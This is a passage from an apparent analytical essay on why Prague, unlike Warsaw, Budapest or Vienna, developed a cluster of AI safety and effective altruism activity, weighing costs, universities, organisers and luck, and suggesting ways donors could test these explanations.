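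One commenter argued that effective altruism would be safer with several smaller centres, in places like Prague, than with nearly everyone working in one American hub. A political backlash there could damage the whole movement, and everyone would be exposed to the same social pressures.

All of this applies to Warsaw and Budapest too. Both are in the EU, have the same rules for short visits and are cheaper than London or San Francisco. Vienna costs more but is also in the EU and easy to reach. These advantages help explain why someone might choose Central Europe over California, but they give little reason to choose Prague over Budapest. The organisers also mentioned that Kepler and Einstein had done important work in Prague, but one could easily list similar figures for Vienna and Budapest.

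Low costs may still have mattered in combination with other causes, because a community that can live on small grants is more likely to survive until it gets a large one.

### Local mathematics and AI

Prague has a strong base in computer science and mathematics. The city has Charles University, the Czech Technical University with its large AI centre, and many AI companies. A group that needs mathematically able recruits would find it harder to start in a city without such institutions.

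The company GoodAI was interested in the risks of advanced AI before ACS existed. In 2018 it ran a contest for ideas on how to prevent a race in which developers neglect safety, and it organised that August's conference on human-level AI. GoodAI later worked on collective learning, a subject close to ACS's interest in systems with many parts. One of its workshops brought together researchers from Google, MIT and the Czech Technical University, but the listed organisers and contributors did not include Kulveit or Gavenčiak.

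The Responsible AI in Prague Initiative, based at the Czech Technical University's Faculty of Electrical Engineering, is an open community of researchers, students, philosophers and social scientists. Some of its work is close to alignment. Members have presented a poster on explainability for AI alignment and, at a conference on large-scale AI risks in Leuven, a framework for judging whether explanations of AI systems are good enough for safety governance.

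The Responsible AI in Prague Initiative began in October 2023 by asking who in Prague was working on AI ethics, safety and governance. According to its *Events* page, it has since held talks on biased decisions and political polarisation, debates after film screenings, and a workshop in October 2026 whose speakers included a human rights lawyer. It also meets for coffee every second Thursday. None of the event titles or summaries listed there mentions ACS or Epistea.

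The city's AI association, prg.ai, is mainly concerned with companies, education and talent. Its *newsletter #52*, from 2025, welcomes a satellite-data company and a bank, and reports that more than 200 firms have joined a national survey of AI providers. The association also takes an interest in safety, and the issue links to an interview about Anthropic's and OpenAI's priorities and advertises an AI safety post at the Czech Technical University. Its news items don't mention ACS or Epistea.

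These lists can't rule out shared students, private advice or people from ACS in the audience. But if the local AI scene had produced the cluster, joint events and projects should be easy to find, and they aren't. ACS's clearest local tie is to its host, the Center for Theoretical Study, which is not an AI institute.

A bigger problem for this explanation is that Warsaw and Vienna also have strong universities, and researchers there work on related problems, including emergent misalignment and safety certificates. A good university may be necessary for a group like ACS, but it can't by itself explain why only one of these cities has such a group.

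### A meeting place or a research centre?

All these explanations depend on Prague being a centre of research, but a sceptic could say that it is mainly a place where researchers from elsewhere meet. In autumn 2022 Epistea hosted about twelve short-term visitors for every long-term resident. Prague had about 20 full-time people, and the organisers' examples of their employers included the American organisations Metaculus, ALLFED (which works on disaster preparedness) and the Center for Applied Rationality.

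*Gradual Disempowerment* supports this view, since most of its authors were not part of ACS when it appeared and the workshops that followed were all in North America. ACS has also advertised jobs that people could do from abroad, and participants in the summer school and AFFINE's seminar go home afterwards. One applicant for the 2022 residency, who led a small group far from any hub, wanted to spend some time in a different community, not to move to Prague permanently.

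The AI–AI bias study is the best evidence on the other side, since most of its authors worked at organisations in Prague. ACS is also a real, though small, research group. However, an affiliation doesn't show where someone lives, and there seems to be no public list of which ACS staff spend most of the year in the city.

On the available evidence, Prague has one small research group and a much larger programme for visitors. It leads the other capitals in bringing people together, but it is not clearly ahead of Warsaw or the Vienna area in producing AI safety research. Experienced organisers, rooms and travel money explain its lead better than strong mathematics departments do.

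### How to tell the explanations apart

Four cities are too few to separate the effects of five causes, especially since Prague had most of them at once. Luck may also have played a part. If all four capitals were equally likely to develop a cluster and Prague happened to hold the first successful events, interested Poles and Hungarians could go there and would have less reason to build something at home. Prague's lead could then become permanent even if it was no better suited than the others.

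Donors could help answer this question by publishing how many applications they received from each city, including those they rejected. If they had turned down similar plans from groups in Warsaw and Budapest, money would look much more important. If nobody there had applied, those cities were probably short of founders or organisers. Past guests could also say which other cities they considered and why they chose Prague. As reasons for coming, a friend at ACS and the offer of a desk and a bed from Epistea would support different explanations.

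Another test is where the people ACS hired after its 2025 advertisement live. If most of them live in London or California and the group does equally good work, its founders and their contacts matter more than the city. If they moved to Prague although they could have lived elsewhere, the city itself has some appeal. If Kulveit left and the summer school and Epistea's services carried on much as before, the operations team would deserve more of the credit than it usually gets.

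A donor could try to repeat Prague's success by paying for a house and an experienced team in Budapest for three years, without first finding a well-connected researcher to lead the project. If a research group formed there, that would count against the view that everything depends on founders. Failure would be harder to interpret, because Budapest would be competing with Prague, which researchers are already used to visiting.
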